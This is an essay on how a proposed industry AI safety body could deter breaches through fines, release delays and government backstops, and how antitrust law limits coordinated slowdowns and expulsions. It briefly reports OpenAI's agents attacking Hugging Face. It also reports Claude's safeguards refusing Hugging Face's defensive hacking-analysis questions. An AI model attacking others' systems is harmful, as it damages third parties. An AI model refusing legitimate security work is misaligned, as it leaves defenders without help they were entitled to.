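Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model a few weeks early, and p, the chance of being fined for it, is 0.25. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the fine has to exceed $500 million / 0.25, or $2 billion. A fine that only matched the gain would leave the company with an expected profit of $375 million from cheating.

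(Here p is the chance of ever facing punishment for a breach, whereas q in the cheating model was the chance of discovery in each quarter.)

Better inspections reduce the fine that the body needs. If p rises to 0.5, $1 billion is enough, but if it falls to 0.1, the fine has to exceed $5 billion. Slow procedures increase the fine needed. If the fine arrives four years after the breach, a company that discounts future money at 12% a year won't be deterred by a fine below about $3.1 billion.

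FINRA's fines are much smaller by comparison. Tastytrade's was $850,000. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading platform Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had imposed until then. With a one in four chance of punishment, a fine of that size would deter a company only from breaches worth up to about $14 million. FINRA can manage with smaller fines because most of its members are much smaller than Google and because it can put a broker out of business. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what is needed, since it allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion could owe $2.1 billion.

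SAFA might do better to delay a member's next release than to fine it. If p is 0.25 and every week of early release is worth about the same, SAFA could delay the company's next model by more than four weeks for each week it gained by cheating. Nobody would have to estimate the gain in dollars, and the penalty would grow as early release became more valuable. But rivals would benefit from the delay, so they shouldn't vote on it.

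Investors can also impose a large cost. If shares in a company worth $1 trillion fall by 0.2%, the company loses $2 billion in value. But shares often move by more than that on an ordinary day, so managers may not worry much about a critical report unless it also drives customers away.

No fine of this kind will deter a company that expects to win the race before it has to pay. Shareholders also bear the cost of a fine, while the executive who approved the breach may already have left. The membership contract could require companies to withhold bonuses from executives who knowingly broke a rule, which would at least give them a personal stake in following the rules.

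### What experiments show about punishment

People often punish free riders even when it costs them money. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had students play the pool game from the Amsterdam experiment on joining, again in groups of four with 20 tokens each per round. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could buy punishment points against them. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. A single point cost one token, and buying many points cost more per point.

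If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 for contributing everything. If each of the others then buys one punishment point against the free rider, that player loses 30% of the 44 tokens, or 13.2, which is more than the 12 gained by contributing nothing.

| Average contribution, as a share of the 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
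|---|---|---|
| Players stay in the same group | 38% | 85% |
| Players change groups every round | 19% | 58% |

The second row is more surprising because players who changed groups punished free riders even though any improvement would mostly benefit strangers. Punishment wasted a lot of money in the early rounds. In later rounds, groups earned more with it than without it, because people contributed more and needed less punishing.

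*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) tested whether people would choose such a system. In each of 30 rounds, 84 students chose between two communities, each with its own common pool. In one, players could pay one token to make another member lose three, or to give a member one token as a reward. The other had no rewards or punishments. At first only about a third of the players chose the community with punishment. By the end more than nine in ten were in it, and they contributed nearly everything they had. Contributions in the other community fell almost to zero.

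This might encourage SAFA's planners, since companies that dislike penalties could change their minds once they see a body with penalties working. But people who left the punishing community also lost their share of its pool. A developer that leaves a safety body still gets most of the benefit of the others' caution and can also take their customers, so it has much less reason to come back.

Punished players in these two experiments also had little chance to take revenge. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players strike back at whoever had punished them, and they did so after about a quarter of punishments. Players became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all. A rich company can strike back by suing, withholding its fees, or filing complaints about its accuser.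 An independent head with secure funding would be harder to frighten than a rival company.

These experiments don't show how a handful of rich firms would behave. The students played for small sums and could see exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas AI companies can hide a breach. Anger seems to explain much of the students' punishment, but a company's board may consult lawyers before it punishes anyone. In a body of three companies, the two that punish also compete with the third, so they may profit from punishing it. The experiments support having some penalty but don't help much in deciding how large it should be.

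### The government backstop

Members might prefer a lenient body even if they all want a respectable one. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an industry body that is supposed to stop its members from cheating customers. The body decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish. It wants its members to do as well as possible, so it investigates less often than customers would like. If a government can investigate too, the body becomes stricter, but only enough to keep the government out.

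Suppose SAFA's members would like it to check 10% of their releases closely, the public would prefer 50%, and the government would step in if the figure fell below 30%. SAFA would check 30%. If a new administration tolerated 15%, SAFA would drop to 15% without changing its rules. An industry body's strictness may therefore depend on the threat of government intervention, even if the government never intervenes.

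This model supports some of the criticism that AI companies received in September 2026. Stan reports that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, joined Bill Gates in criticising the idea that the industry could police itself. Gates is probably right if he was objecting to self-regulation with no outside enforcer behind it. Clegg's objection carries some weight because he spent years defending a large technology company's own rules. But the model also leaves a useful role for a private body, which can handle most of the enforcement itself if the outside threat is strong enough.

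The American government can threaten AI companies. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House task force, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". It also cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Cato, a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody has specified what counts as breaking a commitment or which agency decides. It worries that a president could punish a company for models that seem "too woke", without publishing reasons or allowing an appeal.

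Vague threats are also bad at deterring breaches. Suppose export controls would cost a company $1 billion. The company thinks it has a 30% chance of facing them if it breaks its safety promises, and a 20% chance even if it keeps them, because it might annoy an official in some other way. Breaking the promises then adds only $100 million to its expected loss. If keeping them brought complete protection, breaking them would add $300 million. Export controls would do more for safety if the government published the conditions for imposing them, which could include SAFA's findings.

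### What the state laws add

State law is more predictable. Tam summarises the main requirements. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act comes into force in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, but none has become law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that one of them, the Great American AI Act, would leave the California and Illinois measures in place.

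*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how California lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. California's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Ziosi and colleagues want California to go further by strengthening its system for evaluating models and making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

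The fines in these laws are far too small to deter a profitable breach. If a company has a 25% chance of being fined (p = 0.25), California's limit of $1 million per violation deters only breaches that would gain it up to $250,000. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she announced limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company would probably care more about the investigation and the bad publicity than about the fine.

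SAFA could still use these laws by requiring members to copy its rules into the frameworks they publish under California law. A company that then ignored a SAFA rule would also be breaking a promise that the state can enforce, and SAFA's head could refer the breach to California's attorney general even if nobody in Washington was interested. Illinois's auditors would later provide another check. Companies may resist, as Anthropic did when it kept its fuller policy separate from the document it published for California.

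A false statement is another reason for a referral. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer that advertises its compliance with SAFA's rules while breaking them faces more legal risk than one that makes no such claim.

### Sharing warnings and agreeing to wait

American competition law treats some kinds of cooperation on safety much more harshly than others. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few types, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", which means they don't examine the effects in the particular case. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

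Suppose OpenAI finds a way around its model's safeguards and warns Google that it may also work on Gemini. Both companies can fix the problem and then compete as hard as before. If they instead agree that neither will release its next model before June, customers have to wait, and neither company can win them by releasing sooner. A court could see that agreement as a limit on output.

In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department approved the first kind of cooperation in cybersecurity, stating that competitors could properly share technical information about cyberattacks. According to an analysis on Mondaq, this is a useful model for AI companies that want to exchange information about vulnerabilities, misuse or incidents, provided they leave out prices, costs and plans. Discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation is much riskier, according to the same analysis. Each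 company may still decide on its own to slow down.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court would view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a plan to invest together in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A good motive may not make the first lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

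Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, also doubts that the companies could be trusted to choose the right pace. He argues in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that competitors who agree to limit innovation will choose the amount of innovation that earns them the most, almost certainly much less than is best for everyone else. He prefers a properly run standards organisation. America has about 600 private ones, and courts usually approve reasonable standards written by experts. Members may even agree not to use a product the organisation has found unsafe.

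By Hovenkamp's account, three of SAFA's four planned jobs (supporting tests, writing rules for incident reports and certifying auditors) should be fairly safe. The fourth, spelling out what existing promises require, is riskier where those promises include a pause. A rule that no model may go on sale until it passes a certain test could also delay a release, but it is easier to defend than a common release date because a company that passes quickly can release quickly.

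### When expelling a rival becomes a boycott

Competition law also limits how a body may punish a member. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a buying cooperative that had expelled an office-supplies retailer, according to Justia without explanation, notice or a hearing. Non-members could buy at the same prices as members, but only members received a yearly rebate. The retailer called its expulsion an illegal boycott.

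The Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal. According to LexPlug's *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co. Case Brief*, a court will treat an expulsion as automatically illegal only if the expelled member shows that the group has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. The law firm Severson describes a later case in which a court also asked whether the group could plausibly argue that its rule made the market work better. The journalists who brought that case lost, partly because the association they wanted to join didn't control access to the Hollywood stars they hoped to interview.

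If expulsion from SAFA does a company little harm, it is probably legal but won't deter anyone. If SAFA persuades insurers, chip suppliers and large customers to deal only with its members, expulsion becomes a strong deterrent but also looks much more like an illegal boycott. SAFA's three founders are among the leading developers, so a court might well find that they have market power together.

SAFA could reduce this risk by separating certification from membership. Any developer, including an expelled one, could take the same tests at the same price and get a certificate if it passed. Insurers could then ask for the certificate and ignore membership. An expelled company would still lose its vote and its access to confidential warnings, but it could stay in business by passing the tests.

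Fair procedures would also help protect the body from antitrust liability. Hovenkamp describes how makers of steel electrical conduit organised members of a fire-safety association to vote against plastic conduit, which is now widely used, whatever its merits. In another case, competitors used false statements to get an engineers' society to reject a rival's valve. The Supreme Court found grounds for antitrust liability in both cases. If the body gives a member reasons for expelling it, hears its side and keeps the member's rivals out of the decision, the member will usually have to show that the body discriminated against it or acted in a plainly unreasonable way.

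The cost of a lawsuit may force a small body to close before it can win in court. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large advertisers, claiming that a small safety initiative run by the federation had organised a boycott of the platform. The federation closed the initiative within days, before any court had ruled, saying that the allegations had drained its money. A small body with powerful members needs enough in reserve to pay its lawyers for several years.

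### What officials said in autumn 2026

Dario Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver got a poor reception from regulators. On 15 September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion, asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to the Mondaq analysis. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that he thought the companies wanted barriers against new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver just to talk about safety.

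The Justice Department was more welcoming. Two days after Ferguson spoke, Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern and said none had asked. Later, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would be much broader than the waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" that Amodei had described in September.

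Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing law covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

Company lawyers seem less sure. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. He said antitrust worries had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation by foreign companies, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

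Their caution is easier to understand given that guidance from federal agencies doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. In late 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and have since asked for comments on a replacement. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. That is too slow for dealing with a newly discovered weakness, but probably acceptable for SAFA's rulebook, which its founders could submit before launch.

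### The Banks–Schiff bill

Two months before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had proposed an exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation between companies:

- sharing information or assistance about serious AI security risks
- agreeing to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks

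The risks include weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, theft by China and other named countries, and AI that people can no longer control. The bill also covers AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to one of these.

Companies that agree on a delay would have to notify the Justice Department in writing first, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served any other purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if the delay was likely to make the risks worse overall.

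The bill is much less clear about punishing members. Its protection for sharing information explicitly excludes boycotts. The part on delays has no such exclusion, so a court might decide that it covers reasonable penalties for breaking an agreed delay. Or the court might decide that expelling a competitor is a separate act that the bill doesn't protect. SAFA's lawyers would want Congress to settle this before the body relied on expulsion.

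The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists Google, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm among the bill's supporters. The Just Security article also supports it, and discloses that its writers advised the sponsors on it. The article notes that Congress followed the 2014 guidance on cyberattacks with a law only 20 months later, because companies were still unsure. The current bill hasn't moved that quickly so far, and AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), records nothing after its introduction in the Senate on 23 July.

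For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a politically mixed group of independent antitrust specialists about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another thought agencies should never trade competition against other social benefits, because they have no expertise in doing so. Relying on guidance is reasonable for information sharing but less helpful for an agreed delay, because guidance can't protect companies from the private lawsuits that a delay would probably attract.

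### Would the body be a cartel?

The American Conservative makes the most detailed case that Amodei's plan would create a cartel. It argues that leading developers lose money because each has to keep spending on training to stay ahead. If they all slowed down together, they could spend less without fear of falling behind. The magazine compares this with the 1930s, when the president of General Electric proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help. It adds that American railways lobbied for published prices, which made it easy to spot a railway that was secretly giving discounts. It suggests that embedded evaluators would likewise make it easy to spot an AI company that was secretly breaking the agreement.

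The financial motive could be large. Suppose three companies each plan to spend $20 billion on training next year, then agree to spend a quarter less. Each saves $5 billion and keeps its position relative to the other two, while their customers wait longer for better models. The companies would also find it hard to show, as the Banks–Schiff bill requires, that saving money was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose.

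The comparison with the railways is partly fair, because a safety body, like a cartel, needs to detect and punish members that break the agreement. Inspections and penalties therefore can't show which of the two a group is. The terms of the agreement are much better evidence. A cartel would have no reason to make its members report their own accidents, or to admit a new competitor on equal terms.

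Judged this way, the charge is weak against SAFA as its planners have described it, because none of its four jobs involves setting prices or a common pace. The charge is much stronger against the second step of Amodei's essay, which calls for agreed limits on the pace of progress. Aidan Gomez of Cohere wrote in response to Amodei's plan that the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Critics could make the same complaint about SAFA, but it would be much weaker if SAFA had an independent board, made its reports public, and applied its rules to its founders first.

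Smaller developers have a more practical worry about cost. If a full set of tests costs $5 million, Google will hardly notice, but a start-up with $50 million would spend a tenth of its money on them. A start-up whose model is far behind the frontier shouldn't have to take the tests, and the body's founders could pay for the start-ups that do.

The American Conservative also points out that Hugging Face couldn't use Claude to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents, because Claude's safeguards blocked questions about hacking, so it used a Chinese open model instead. If a shared body made every member adopt the same safeguards, other defenders could have this problem too, so its rules should let trusted security teams use models without some of the usual restrictions.

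Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Outsiders cannot determine the companies' motives, but SAFA could make it harder to run a cartel disguised as a safety effort. The Banks–Schiff bill would keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, but SAFA could publish its own account of every agreed delay, including the danger that justified it, its end date, and how much each member expected to save. It could also require members to spend those savings on safety research, which would remove much of the profit from slowing down for reasons other than safety.
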